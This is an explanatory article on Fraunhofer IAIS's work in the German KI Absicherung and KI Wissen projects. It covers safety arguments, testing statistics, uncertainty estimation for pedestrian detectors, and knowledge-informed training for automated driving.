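# Fraunhofer IAIS in the KI Absicherung and KI Wissen projects on safe AI for automated driving

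## KI Absicherung from 2019: the consortium and its safety case

KI Absicherung (roughly, "making AI safe") and KI Wissen ("AI knowledge") were German car industry research projects on automated driving. The first, from 2019 to 2022, looked for a method of arguing that a learned pedestrian detector is safe enough to use in a car. The second, from 2021 to 2023, tried to build existing knowledge, such as physical laws and traffic rules, into learned driving functions. Fraunhofer IAIS, the Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, took part in both. It is based in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, and belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's main organisation for applied research.

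### What the safety standards left open

An automated car needs a perception function, the part of the driving system that turns data from cameras or lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into a description of the surroundings. For city traffic, engineers build this function with deep neural networks (DNNs), models with many layers that learn from examples, because nobody has managed to write rules that pick out every pedestrian in a crowded street. Engineers show the network many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters until its outputs come close to the labels.

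A detection network can work well on average and still be hard to prove reliable. For each object, it outputs a box, a category such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score meant to indicate how likely the category is to be right. Researchers at a sister institute of IAIS concede in Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* that the networks of the time fell short of ordinary safety expectations, such as a detection rate above 99 percent, and that nobody can fully guarantee that they work correctly.

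Carmakers have to make a safety case for functions of this kind, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The project's papers also call it an "assurance case". Two international standards apply, and Burton, Hellert and colleagues explain why neither was enough in a chapter of the 2022 book *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*. The five authors came from Volkswagen, Bosch, Continental and two Fraunhofer institutes, including IAIS.

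ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how well people could still control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, and higher levels call for stricter development methods. For software, the standard contains desirable properties, such as freedom from division by zero, and methods for checking them, but no failure rates. A DNN can pass all of those checks and still miss a man in a dark coat, because the error doesn't come from a faulty line of code.

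ISO 21448, still a draft for most of the project, covers cases where everything works as built but the function is not good enough for the situation. Engineers look for scenarios where such a performance limit becomes dangerous, fix those, and try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. This approach fits a DNN much better. The draft also called for a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard, but it gave no method for choosing the number or for showing that a learned function meets it.

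Burton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what they call the semantic gap. Society and the law expect a car not to run people over, but that expectation is partly unspoken, and someone has to turn it into complete technical requirements. Developers have to do this when they write the specification for ordinary software, but they can train a DNN on images without ever writing one.

### The consortium

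The VDA, the German car industry's association, ran a flagship initiative on autonomous and connected driving. *KI-Familie*, an overview by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), lists four AI projects under this initiative, all with funding from the federal economics ministry: KI Absicherung, KI Delta Learning, KI Data Tooling and KI Wissen. Together they were to cover validating AI functions, extending existing AI modules, handling training and test data, and combining knowledge with machine learning.

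KI Absicherung, the earlier of the two projects, ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), it had a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million in public funding. The 24 partners were four carmakers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers (including Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF), seven technology firms, and eight universities and research institutes. The figure of 28 partners in Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* probably also includes three external technology firms and the company that handled project management.

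The work was divided into five subprojects. The first built the pedestrian detectors that the others examined. Hüger (2021) describes five of these networks in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a talk he gave for Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD. Intel's network assigns a category to every pixel, Opel's draws two-dimensional boxes around pedestrians, BMW's draws three-dimensional ones, ZF's outlines each person separately, and Heidelberg University's estimates body posture. The second subproject produced synthetic street scenes for training and testing, which have the advantage that the simulation records exactly where every pedestrian stands. The third assembled a toolbox of methods for finding or reducing weaknesses in the networks, about 80 of them by Hüger's count. The fourth had to combine the results into one safety argument. The fifth handled management, publicity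 and contact with standards bodies.

Volkswagen led the consortium, and IAIS was its deputy and scientific coordinator. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz et al., 2021) is the clearest product of that coordinating role. It describes the overall method, including how specifications, data, training, safety measures and risk analysis should fit together. Michael Mock, the first author, worked at IAIS, and his six co-authors came from Volkswagen, Bosch and BMW. Mock also co-wrote the 2022 chapter with four others. IAIS contributed technical work too, including ScrutinAI, a visual tool for finding a network's weak spots.

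KI Absicherung dealt with single AI functions. *KI-Absicherung*, the final report of the supplier Valeo (Nagel, 2022), explains that a neighbouring group of VDA projects handled validation of the complete chain in an automated vehicle. The pedestrian detector therefore needed a safety argument that others could later include in a safety argument for the whole car.

### From a street junction to a safety goal

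Mock and colleagues take what they call a risk-based approach, in which engineers first work out what could go wrong in the car and then decide what the network has to achieve.

The partners began with the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the driving function should work. KI Absicherung chose pedestrians at urban junctions. Nagel describes how the partners compared 19 candidate street settings and picked two for the next batch of synthetic images. They also listed what can vary in such a scene (people, objects, weather, light) in a machine-readable catalogue. This work is tedious but necessary, since nobody can tell whether a test set covers the domain without a list of what the domain contains.

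In Hüger's diagram of the system architecture, camera images go through preprocessing to the DNN, and its output goes through post-processing to a supervisor that checks whether the result is plausible. A monitor runs in parallel. The partners' intended application was emergency braking for pedestrians. How well the detector must perform depends on how many of its mistakes the rest of the system can catch.

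The partners' methods for the hazard analysis included System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for dangerous or missing commands as well as broken parts. The analysis centred on the case where the car does not brake although a pedestrian is inside the zone that is critical at its current speed. The engineers worked backwards from this case to "loss scenarios". Each scenario describes a cause, such as a known weakness of DNNs, an event that triggers it, and the possible consequences. It ends with a requirement that would prevent the sequence.

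The matching safety goal is that the system recognises every relevant pedestrian early enough for the car to brake or swerve. *KI Absicherung*, the German Aerospace Center's final report (Gimm and Schicktanz, 2022), gives this goal as an example. The goal depends heavily on what "relevant" means, and the partners spent part of a two-day workshop in Sankt Augustin in December 2019 agreeing on that.

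### Turning "detect a pedestrian" into a contract

A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague to test. It leaves unclear whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, at what distance detection must begin, and whether a person must be detected when a parked van hides their legs. Burton and colleagues recommend answering such questions in a safety contract, which lists what a component guarantees under stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings.

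In their example, a detector that draws two-dimensional boxes, the assumptions concern the components around it. Engineers know the quality of the camera signal or can determine it during development. A second component after the detector checks whether the detections make sense over time and compares them with radar and lidar. The guarantee might then be that the detector places a box around every person who is at most 50 metres away and at least half visible (these figures are invented here for illustration). The guarantee in one component's contract can serve as an assumption in the next, so the engineers who design the braking function need to know the detector's guarantee but not how its network works.

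Valeo applied the same idea to the safety argument itself. A team could put its reasoning for one requirement in a contract, and the team above would rely only on the guarantee. Nagel reports that at the end of 2020 the partners were still discussing what a guarantee can mean when the component is a DNN, which is certain to fail sometimes.

Burton and colleagues set a numerical acceptance criterion that limits the probability of the guarantee failing. Their example for the pedestrian detector is a remaining accuracy rate of 95%, with the residual errors spread equally across all scenarios.

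The remaining accuracy rate is the proportion of inputs that result in a true positive detection with a confidence score above a chosen threshold, such as 70%. If the inputs are 1,000 pedestrians, a rate of 95% means that the detector finds 950 of them correctly with a confidence above 70%. For each of the other 50, the network may have drawn no box, put one in the wrong place, or found the person correctly but with a confidence of only 60%. A rate of 95% therefore means that the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians.

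A 5% target for emergency braking makes sense only in combination with the second component, because the two must rarely overlook the same pedestrian. It would be unacceptable for one component alone. The figure was an illustration, and Burton and colleagues add that anyone setting such a value needs to understand the limits of both components in detail.

### When two miss rates may be multiplied

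It is tempting to multiply. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians and the monitoring component, working from radar and lidar, misses 2%. These rates, like all the others in this example, are invented. The product is 0.1%, or one pedestrian in 1,000. But the general rule is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the detector has missed).

The last factor equals the monitor's ordinary 2% only if the two components' errors are independent, so that a miss by the detector does not change the monitor's chances. On streets the errors are not independent, because someone half hidden behind a van is hard for both a camera and a lidar to see.

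Suppose that one pedestrian in ten is in such a difficult position, that the errors are independent within each group, and that the overall miss rates are still 5% and 2%.

| Invented example | Share of pedestrians | Detector misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Difficult view | 10% | 41% | 11% | 4.51% |
| All pedestrians | 100% | 5% | 2% | 0.46% |

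Both components now miss 4.6 in 1,000 pedestrians, more than four times the simple product. In the worst case, the detector misses every pedestrian the monitor misses, and the figure is 20 in 1,000.

This is why the second half of the acceptance criterion matters as much as the 95%. If the detector missed 5% of people in both the clear and the difficult group, the joint rate would drop back to exactly 0.1%, even with the monitor as uneven as before. Spreading errors equally therefore gives much of the benefit of independence, but only across scenarios that someone has thought to separate, and errors may still coincide within each scenario. A check of detections over time has a further weakness. Because it works on the detector's own output, it can't catch a pedestrian who never appears there.

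A monitor may also turn out not to work. Nagel describes Valeo's test of one candidate, a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it). The engineers hoped it would handle unfamiliar images visibly worse, which would provide a warning while the car was driving. Valeo trained Bosch's version on synthetic street scenes at dawn, then tested it on winter nights, autumn and rain. None of the six measures the engineers tried separated the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, and they concluded that they could not confirm its effectiveness for the planned use. Other candidates may still work, but a safety case that had assumed a small miss rate for this monitor would have been wrong.

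### Drawing the argument

The partners drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical language for safety cases. A GSN diagram is a tree with a goal at the top, which is a claim such as "the car recognises every relevant pedestrian in time". A strategy below the goal explains how to split the claim into smaller ones, and the evidence is at the bottom. Boxes at the side contain assumptions, justifications and context.

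One branch of the safety case for the pedestrian detector runs roughly as follows. The main claim is that the detector fulfils its contract. To support it, the engineers address each DNN insufficiency in turn, meaning each weakness typical of neural networks that can make a system unsafe. For brittleness, one such weakness, a smaller claim is that the detector keeps its performance when the image contains glare, noise or motion blur. The evidence is a test that compares results on clean and disturbed images. Burton and colleagues sort such evidence into four categories. Mixed teams of specialists produced it in what the project called evidence workstreams.

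The work package on the argument began with several separate strategies, including one for showing that the data sufficed and another for showing that developers had implemented the function correctly. In the first half of 2021 the partners judged this approach less promising and, as Nagel recounts, moved their effort to the workstreams. Valeo had drawn a branch for a method called Meta LRP, but the partners left it out of the overall tree because no experiment yet supported it.

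A tree shows how claims support one another, but not how much to believe them. Valeo tried to add that with Dempster–Shafer theory, a form of probability calculus that expresses belief as an interval, with a wide interval meaning that little is known. Experts judge the lowest claims, and a calculation combines their judgements up the tree to produce a verdict on whether to accept the main goal and a measure of how certain that verdict is. The method makes gaps in knowledge explicit, but its inputs are still expert opinions, and the calculation cannot make them more accurate.

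### No complete proof, and a claim of consensus

According to Gimm and Schicktanz, the work package on the safety argument started from the premise that an AI function is so complex, and depends so much on its data, that it is hard to argue for its safety without additional measures around it. The package was meant to show by example how to derive a safety argument from evidence. It did not aim at a complete safety proof for any specific pedestrian detector, so none of the networks from Opel, BMW or the others had a finished safety case when the project ended.

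According to Nagel, the project's test results in mid-2021 mainly concerned the detection of pedestrians in flat images. A braking system also has to estimate distance, predict where the person is going and plan a response, and the engineers used imaginary algorithms for those parts. Burton and colleagues think a convincing safety case for a learned function is possible, provided that the system's design allows for the function's insufficiencies and that engineers can determine the remaining failures with enough confidence. They describe deciding how much remaining risk society should accept as an open challenge.

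Fraunhofer IAIS was more confident on 21 June 2022, two days before the final event in Berlin, when it announced that the project had created "an industry consensus for a methodological approach" to building evidence-based safety arguments. This is consistent with the missing proof, because people can agree on how to make a safety case without having made one. But the claim goes further than other partners' statements. Nagel and Gimm and Schicktanz, writing in December 2022, treat consensus as something the project should support or eventually reach, and umlaut, an engineering firm in the consortium, states the same aim in wording it attributes to Volkswagen. Final reports often copy their goals from the original proposal, so the difference may mean little.

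Volkswagen, BMW, Opel, Bosch and Continental, which make up a substantial part of the German car industry, worked together on one method for three years. The partners did not include Mercedes-Benz or any licensing authority or certification body. The partners planned to take their results to standards committees, including the one preparing ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, and companies from outside the project would have a say in those committees.

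## Evidence from testing pedestrian detectors, 2020 to 2022

The safety argument for a pedestrian detector ultimately relies on test results, so the partners in KI Absicherung had to decide which results would count as evidence. Burton and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: measured failure rates, tests for specific weaknesses, evidence that the measures taken during development are effective, and evidence that safeguards work while the car is driving.

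### Four kinds of evidence

To measure a failure rate, engineers run the detector on labelled test images and count its mistakes. They usually decide what counts as a detection using intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Engineers pick a threshold, often 0.5, and count any box that scores above it as a detection. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of pedestrians counted as missed even though the detector hasn't changed, so Burton and colleagues want the test report to justify the choice. They also want the report to weight the errors, since standard scores give a false alarm the same weight as an overlooked pedestrian.

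Tests for specific weaknesses, such as comparing results on clean and disturbed images, also help engineers judge how far to trust a measured failure rate. If slight motion blur makes a detector miss pedestrians, its failure rate on sharp images is a poor predictor of its performance on a bumpy road.

One of the development measures was AugMix, which Hüger presented as a remedy for brittleness. Developers train the network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, then test it on 14 kinds of distortion that were absent from the training. When no such direct test of a measure's effect on the detector is available, Burton and colleagues accept a qualitative argument backed by figures on how thoroughly the developers applied the measure.

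Some safeguards in operation detect when the car has left its operational design domain. A map and the car's position are enough to tell that it is no longer at an urban junction, and a rain sensor can detect rain. Unfamiliar images are harder to recognise. The safety case for a method that recognises them needs an argument that the data used to build it were sufficient, and a test of how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar images, a kind of test that Valeo's autoencoder failed.

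### What 3,000 encounters can prove

It would be simplest to rely on the failure rate alone. Suppose a detector encounters 3,000 pedestrians in a test and misses none. If its true miss rate is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is

(1 − p)^3000.

If the detector missed 0.1% of pedestrians, the chance of it missing none in 3,000 independent encounters would be about 5%. The most the engineers can claim with 95% confidence is therefore that the miss rate is below about 0.1%, or one pedestrian in 1,000. A single miss would have raised this bound to about 0.16%, and lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 encounters without a miss.

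Even this modest result depends on the encounters being independent, which is rarely true of road data. A camera records the same person many times in a row. If the 3,000 images show 100 people 30 times each, and the detector either finds a person in all 30 images or misses them in all 30, the test amounts to 100 encounters and the bound rises to about 3%. Similar scenes also tend to cause similar mistakes. *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, an article from the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research institute in which IAIS is a partner, notes that a model that is weak in one scene will probably be weak in the ones that follow.

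The encounters must also represent the traffic the car will meet, and even a representative sample contains few unusual cases. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, the test includes about 15 wheelchair users. Even if the detector finds all 15, the result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 18% for this group. This uncertainty matters for a safety contract that requires errors to be spread equally across scenarios.

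Solving the problem with more driving would be too expensive. *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations* (Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila, 2021) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate an automated vehicle's reliability with 95% confidence. They would have to repeat this after every major software update.

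### Evidence workstreams

An evidence workstream brings together four roles. The method developer builds a measure against a weakness of the detector. The data engineer creates and manages the images and estimates how well they cover the domain. The test engineer specifies the test, and the safety engineer makes sure that the results are valid evidence for the safety case. On Hüger's slides, the method developer has a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy". The procedure runs as follows:

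1. The method developer and the safety engineer keep a catalogue of possible measures and rank those that address the weakness.
2. The test engineer designs a test for the chosen measure, and the method developer and safety engineer define a metric that reflects safety.
3. The data engineer checks whether the available images allow a statistically significant result.
4. The method developer implements the measure and runs the test.
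5. If the measure works well enough, the team adds it to the system, and the safety engineer uses the result as evidence.

If the measure fails, the team can improve it or combine it with another one and test again. The team can also choose a new measure from the catalogue and go back to designing a test. If a weakness remains, the engineers may have to change the safety requirements or add a component to the car.

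The division of labour is sensible, because a machine-learning researcher working alone will tend to report average accuracy, which is of little use to a safety engineer. But the method developers test their own methods, and repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a team tries 20 useless measures, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A second test of the successful measure on fresh images would expose most lucky passes, but the published procedure doesn't include one.

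### A catalogue of about 80 mechanisms

The teams could choose from about 80 methods in the project's toolbox, but Hüger's September 2021 slides don't show how many had passed a test of effectiveness.

The project's public guide to the field was *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021). Its 41 authors came from 16 organisations, and ten of the authors, including Houben, were at IAIS. They define a safety mechanism as a method that addresses one or more safety concerns in a feasible way. The chapters cover the choice of training data, robust training, defences against manipulated images, uncertainty estimates, formal verification, and the compression of networks so that they run fast enough in a car.

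Houben and colleagues conclude that a safety argument for a complex system will often need a variety of mechanisms, because most mechanisms target only one insufficiency. For example, training on noisy images may make a detector more robust to noise without making its confidence scores more reliable.

Many of the methods were also not ready for pedestrian detection. Researchers had developed techniques for recognising unfamiliar inputs mainly on image classification, where the network assigns one category to a whole picture. A street scene contains many objects, and an unfamiliar one may fill only a small part of the image. The survey describes it as an open question whether the most promising techniques would work well for detection, so it gave the workstreams a list of candidates to test.

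### Synthetic streets and their metadata

The partners did much of this testing on the project's synthetic street scenes. Hüger credits the images to BIT Technology Solutions and Mackevision. The simulations recorded each pedestrian's position, along with semantic metadata, which describe a scene in terms people understand. For the whole image, the metadata include the sun's angle and the weather. For each pedestrian, they include age, gender, clothing colour and whether something hides the person from view. Adding all this to real photographs by hand would be slow and expensive, whereas a simulation already contains most of it.

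Engineers can use metadata to break an average score down by group. This can show that a detector with a respectable overall score does badly on children at dusk.

Gannamaneni and colleagues, all at IAIS, tried this kind of testing in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The Lamarr Institute's profile of Gannamaneni links the research to "AI assurance in the field of autonomous driving", probably a translation of KI Absicherung, but the experiment used its own images. The researchers modified the simulator to record which digital figure stood where, and generated 10,099 images of a small town. They used 7,394 of these to train a network that assigns a category to every pixel, and repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

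They also built test sets in which only one thing changed. In one set of 2,046 images, a single pedestrian appeared at different positions between 10 and 35 metres from the car. The network recognised nearby pedestrians better, as expected, but its performance also differed between the left and right sides. In another set, the researchers kept the position the same and swapped in each of CARLA's 26 pedestrian figures.

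Gannamaneni and colleagues found no direct correspondence between imbalances in the training data and a network's weak spots, so developers cannot rely on fixing each weakness by adding images of a rare type. Testing one property at a time can also mislead. For example, a low score for pedestrians in red shirts might be due to shadow if they happened to stand in darker places. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) examined this kind of weakness again with the same dataset.

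### From synthetic images to real roads

Tests on simulated streets may show weaknesses that a pedestrian detector doesn't have on real streets, and may miss some that it does have. An IAIS experiment addressed this problem directly, although the paper's acknowledgements name ML2R, another publicly funded project, rather than KI Absicherung. Some of the paper's co-authors worked at Volkswagen and CARIAD.

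In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) started with 500 real street images in which every pixel was labeled with what it shows. A generative model used only these labels to produce an artificial image of each scene. The researchers then tested a network trained on real images on both versions. If test results carry over from synthetic to real images, the network should do well or badly on the same scenes in both versions.

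For cars and for people, the scores on the real and synthetic versions had a correlation of about 0.7, which the researchers call surprisingly strong. For the average over all categories in an image, the correlation was only 0.40, or 0.46 on a larger set of 15,000 images. Squaring these correlations shows that the synthetic score accounts for about half of the variation in the real score for people, but only a sixth to a fifth for the average over all categories.

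The mistakes also differed between real and synthetic images. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a second program to tell from the network's output alone whether the input had been real or synthetic. It did this easily, and did even better when given only complete errors. Synthetic tests therefore seem useful for finding suspected weaknesses, which engineers can then check on real images, but not for estimating how often a detector will fail on the road. Results from the project's own synthetic images may carry over to real images less well than the results here, because the generative model used in this study had learned its style from the same collection of real street scenes.

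Synthetic images have done better as training material. *MOTSynth* (2021), a dataset of more than 1.3 million computer-generated frames, could replace real training images for pedestrian detection in several scenarios, but a detector trained on synthetic images still needs to be tested on real ones.

### ScrutinAI and the 40 missed pedestrians

ScrutinAI, the IAIS tool for finding weak spots, combines the metadata and the detector's results in one table. An analyst can filter the table with a text query, plot one property against another, and select points in the plot to see the corresponding images. The analyst forms a hypothesis, checks it, and reports the findings to the developers.

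In *ScrutinAI* (2022), Haedecke, Mock and Akila tried this on an intermediate version of a detector trained on the project's synthetic images. The detector was a modified SSD, a 2016 network design that draws boxes around objects in a single pass. Each pedestrian had a safety category in the metadata, with category 1 for those most dangerous to miss. The analysts found 40 category 1 pedestrians whom the detector had missed even though nothing in the scene hid them from view.

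A clearly visible person close to the car should be easy to detect. The analysts suspected that position in the image played a role and plotted it. Of the 40 people, 36 were at the left or right edge. The analysts then opened the images and saw that the edge cut off most of these people, leaving them barely visible, although the metadata counted them as unoccluded.

A second plot, of position against the number of visible pixels, showed that the detector had also missed some large pedestrians, including one standing in the middle of the image. The detector was remarkably good at finding people who sat in a tree or hid behind one.

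Haedecke and colleagues concluded that the detector's occasional poor performance on large pedestrians was a real weakness. They also concluded that the test was flawed, because the category 1 label on almost invisible people made the evaluation "unfair" to the detector. They reported both problems to the developers of the data, the metrics and the model, and say that this led to improvements in the project's next release, but they don't give scores from before and after.

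If engineers correct the labelling fault by removing the barely visible people from category 1, the number of critical misses could fall from 40 to not much more than four without any change to the network. This is legitimate if the safety contract covers only pedestrians who are sufficiently visible. But someone beside the car is still in danger when only their elbow is in the front camera's view, so another camera or sensor has to detect them.

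The case study shows that the tool can turn a list of failures into specific problems that developers can work on. It can't show how safe the detector was, because 40 misses mean little without the total number of category 1 pedestrians. It also doesn't show how many weaknesses an analyst would overlook, since people test the hypotheses that occur to them, using the properties that someone chose to record. The study covered one unfinished network on synthetic images, so newer detectors may have quite different weaknesses.

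Burton and colleagues give a second example, with a network that labels pixels. Some large pedestrians again had low scores, and several of them turned out to be riding bicycles. The network may therefore have handled cyclists badly, but Burton and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis for further analysis.

### Measuring a detector's uncertainty

ScrutinAI helps during development, but in traffic, a braking system would benefit from knowing how far off a bounding box might be. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020) developed a method for estimating this in *Wasserstein Dropout*. KI Absicherung funded the two lead researchers.

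Their starting point was Monte Carlo dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network and runs it many times on the same image. If the answers differ widely, the uncertainty is high. The difficulty lies in the training. Let m be the average answer, s the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) and y the correct value. Ordinary training minimises, on average,

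(m − y)² + s²,

which pushes the spread towards zero even where the network keeps making errors. Wasserstein dropout minimises a different quantity:

(m − y)² + (s − √((m − y)² + s²))².

If the average answer is wrong by 3 pixels (an invented figure), the ordinary formula gives 9 with no spread and 25 with a spread of 4, so training favours a network that shows no uncertainty even when it is wrong. The new formula gives 18 with no spread and 10 with a spread of 4, so training favours a wide spread where errors persist.

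Sicking and colleagues tested both versions with SqueezeDet, a compact object detector from 2017, on six driving datasets, including one of simulated images and one of only night scenes. They measured the calibration error, which shows how poorly the stated uncertainties match the actual errors and is ideally zero. On KITTI, the smallest dataset, the new method reduced it from 0.825 to 0.433. The boxes remained practically as accurate, with an average IoU of 0.694 instead of 0.695.

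The new method had the lower calibration error on five of the six datasets when the researchers blurred the images, and on four of the six when they added noise. On KITTI, its error was slightly higher in both cases.

For a safety case, the worst errors matter more than the average. Sicking and colleagues divided each error by its stated uncertainty and averaged the largest 1% of the results. Ideal uncertainty estimates would give about 2.9. On the KITTI test images, the figure was 42 for Monte Carlo dropout and 18 for the new method. That is a large improvement, but a braking system that relied on the stated uncertainty would still badly underestimate the error in those cases.

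The method also estimates uncertainty only for the position and size of boxes the detector has drawn, so it gives no warning when the detector misses a pedestrian completely.

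## KI Wissen, 2021 to 2023: building knowledge into driving AI

The partners in KI Wissen, the last of the four VDA projects to start, wanted driving networks to use existing knowledge as well as training examples. *Hybrid AI methods for more security and data efficiency*, an account by fortiss, a Munich research institute that took part, gives two reasons: training data contain too few dangerous situations, and networks have to learn from data, at great expense, many things that people already know.

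Recording more data won't easily fill the first gap. In *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, the project's survey of the field, Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) point out that such data are costly and that ethics also limits their collection. For example, it would be unethical to drive a car towards real pedestrians to film near-collisions.

### Partners, money and the share of IAIS

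The project began in January 2021, led by the car supplier Continental. Automotive Agentur's one-page profile, *Projektsteckbrief Autonomes Fahren*, lists December 2023 as the end date. fortiss lists a duration of 39 months, which would put the end in March 2024, when the partners presented their results in Frankfurt. The project probably received a three-month extension.

The profile lists 15 partners, counting the two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and FOKUS, separately. Continental and fortiss also give 15, but Fraunhofer FOKUS's *KI-Wissen* gives 16. The sixteenth may be Saarland University, which had an author on the survey but is not on the profile's list. That list includes the suppliers Bosch and Valeo and the federal road research institute BASt, but no carmakers, whereas KI Absicherung had four.

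Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024) puts the total budget at more than €25 million. The €17.4 million in the profile is the public funding ("Fördervolumen"), which therefore covered up to about 70% of the budget, compared with 47% in KI Absicherung.

Three subprojects researched knowledge integration, which puts knowledge into a model, knowledge extraction, which gets it out in a form people can understand, and knowledge conformity, which checks whether a model's outputs agree with that knowledge. A fourth subproject tested the methods in three use cases. Continental reports 17 patent applications from the project, 13 of them its own.

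FOKUS worked on translating traffic law into a form software can use. The engineering firm e:fs built a model of physical causes and effects, and fortiss worked mainly on recognising objects and pedestrians. Little public information exists on IAIS's share. The official project entry, Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *KI Wissen*, gives little beyond the title and the funder, and the survey lists IAIS and FOKUS authors under one affiliation. Three of the 11 people under that affiliation, Laura von Rueden, Sebastian Houben and Kostadin Cvejoski, also published from IAIS that year on knowledge in machine learning.

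IAIS's earlier work also influenced the project. Continental's researchers took their definition of "informed" learning from a 2021 survey led by von Rueden. The Lamarr Institute's *Informed Machine Learning* lists four places where knowledge can enter: the training data, the range of models considered, the learning algorithm and the finished model. For a driving function, that knowledge might take the form of simulated near-collisions, a network limited to paths a car could physically follow, a penalty during training, and a check on the outputs, respectively.

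### A penalty for breaking a rule

The penalty is the easiest of these to write down. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Engineers can add a second term for violations of a rule:

L = L_data + λ · L_rule

The factor λ (lambda) determines how much the rule counts relative to the data.

Suppose a network has to predict where a car will go as it approaches a bend, and chooses among three paths. According to the recording, which provides the label, the car followed the bend. Let L_data be the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that path, and let L_rule be the probability it gave to leaving the road. With λ = 1 and invented probabilities, two possible predictions compare as follows:

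| Prediction | Follows the bend (correct) | Turns into a side street | Leaves the road | L_data | L_rule | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Second | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The data term is the same for both predictions because it depends only on the correct path. The rule term gives the second prediction a lower loss, so training moves probability away from driving into a field even if no recording shows that this is unlikely. If λ were 0.01, the two losses would differ by only 0.002, and the rule would hardly affect training.

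A large λ causes trouble when the rule has exceptions. FOKUS gives the example of a deer on the road, which may force a driver to cross a solid centre line. If the rule forbids crossing the line and the recorded driver crossed it, the loss for that example is

L = −ln p + λp,

where p is the probability of the path across the line. For any λ above 1, this loss is smallest at p = 1/λ. With λ = 5, training therefore pushes the network towards giving the correct path a probability of only 20%.

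Even λ = 1 distorts the result if the network's input doesn't show the deer. Suppose drivers cross the line in 10% of situations that look identical to the network, and otherwise all take the same lawful path. Without the penalty, the network would learn the correct figure of 10%. With it, the loss is smallest at about 5%, so the network would predict only half as many oncoming cars swerving into the automated car's lane as there really are. Such a rule may therefore be suitable for planning the car's own route but harmful for predicting what others do.

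### Teaching a path predictor where the road is

The project funded work by Continental and Humboldt University in Berlin that compared this kind of penalty with a less rigid method. In *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction*, Schlauch, Klein and Wirth (2022) used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 traffic scenes of 20 seconds each. They started with CoverNet, a 2020 network that receives a bird's-eye picture of the scene and picks the most likely future path from a fixed set of paths, 415 in this case. They added the knowledge that vehicles stay on the drivable area shown on the map.

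Their own method has two stages. The network first learns which of the 415 paths lie entirely on the drivable area, which requires only the map and no record of where anyone went. The result is a probability distribution for each of the network's parameters, with a mean and a spread. The network then learns from 32,186 recorded movements, and training minimises

(prediction loss) + β · (distance between the new and old distributions).

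This resembles the earlier formula, but it penalizes changes in the parameters instead of directly penalizing paths off the road. The penalty is larger for parameters that the first stage determined more precisely. Strong evidence in the recordings can override the map knowledge, which has more influence when there are few recordings.

Schlauch and colleagues compared five versions using all, half and a tenth of the recordings. They always used the maps of all scenes for the first stage, reasoning that maps are much cheaper than recordings. The error below is the average distance in metres between the most likely predicted path and the real one. The road score measures how well the predicted paths stay within the drivable area, and 1 is the best value.

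| Version | Error, all data | Error, half | Error, a tenth | Road score, all data | Road score, half | Road score, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | 4.77 | 5.47 | 6.37 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| CoverNet with penalty | 4.88 | 5.84 | 6.77 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| CoverNet pre-trained on the road task | 4.70 | 5.24 | 6.41 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Probabilistic CoverNet, no added knowledge | 4.13 | 4.61 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
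| Probabilistic CoverNet with map knowledge | 3.99 | 4.30 | 5.51 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The penalty made predictions less accurate at every amount of data. It improved the road score with all or half of the recordings, but not with a tenth, where extra knowledge should have been most useful. However, it reduced the error slightly with finer or coarser sets of paths. The researchers used an optimiser to find the λ between 0.01 and 1 that gave the best predictions, and it returned 0.01, the lowest value allowed.

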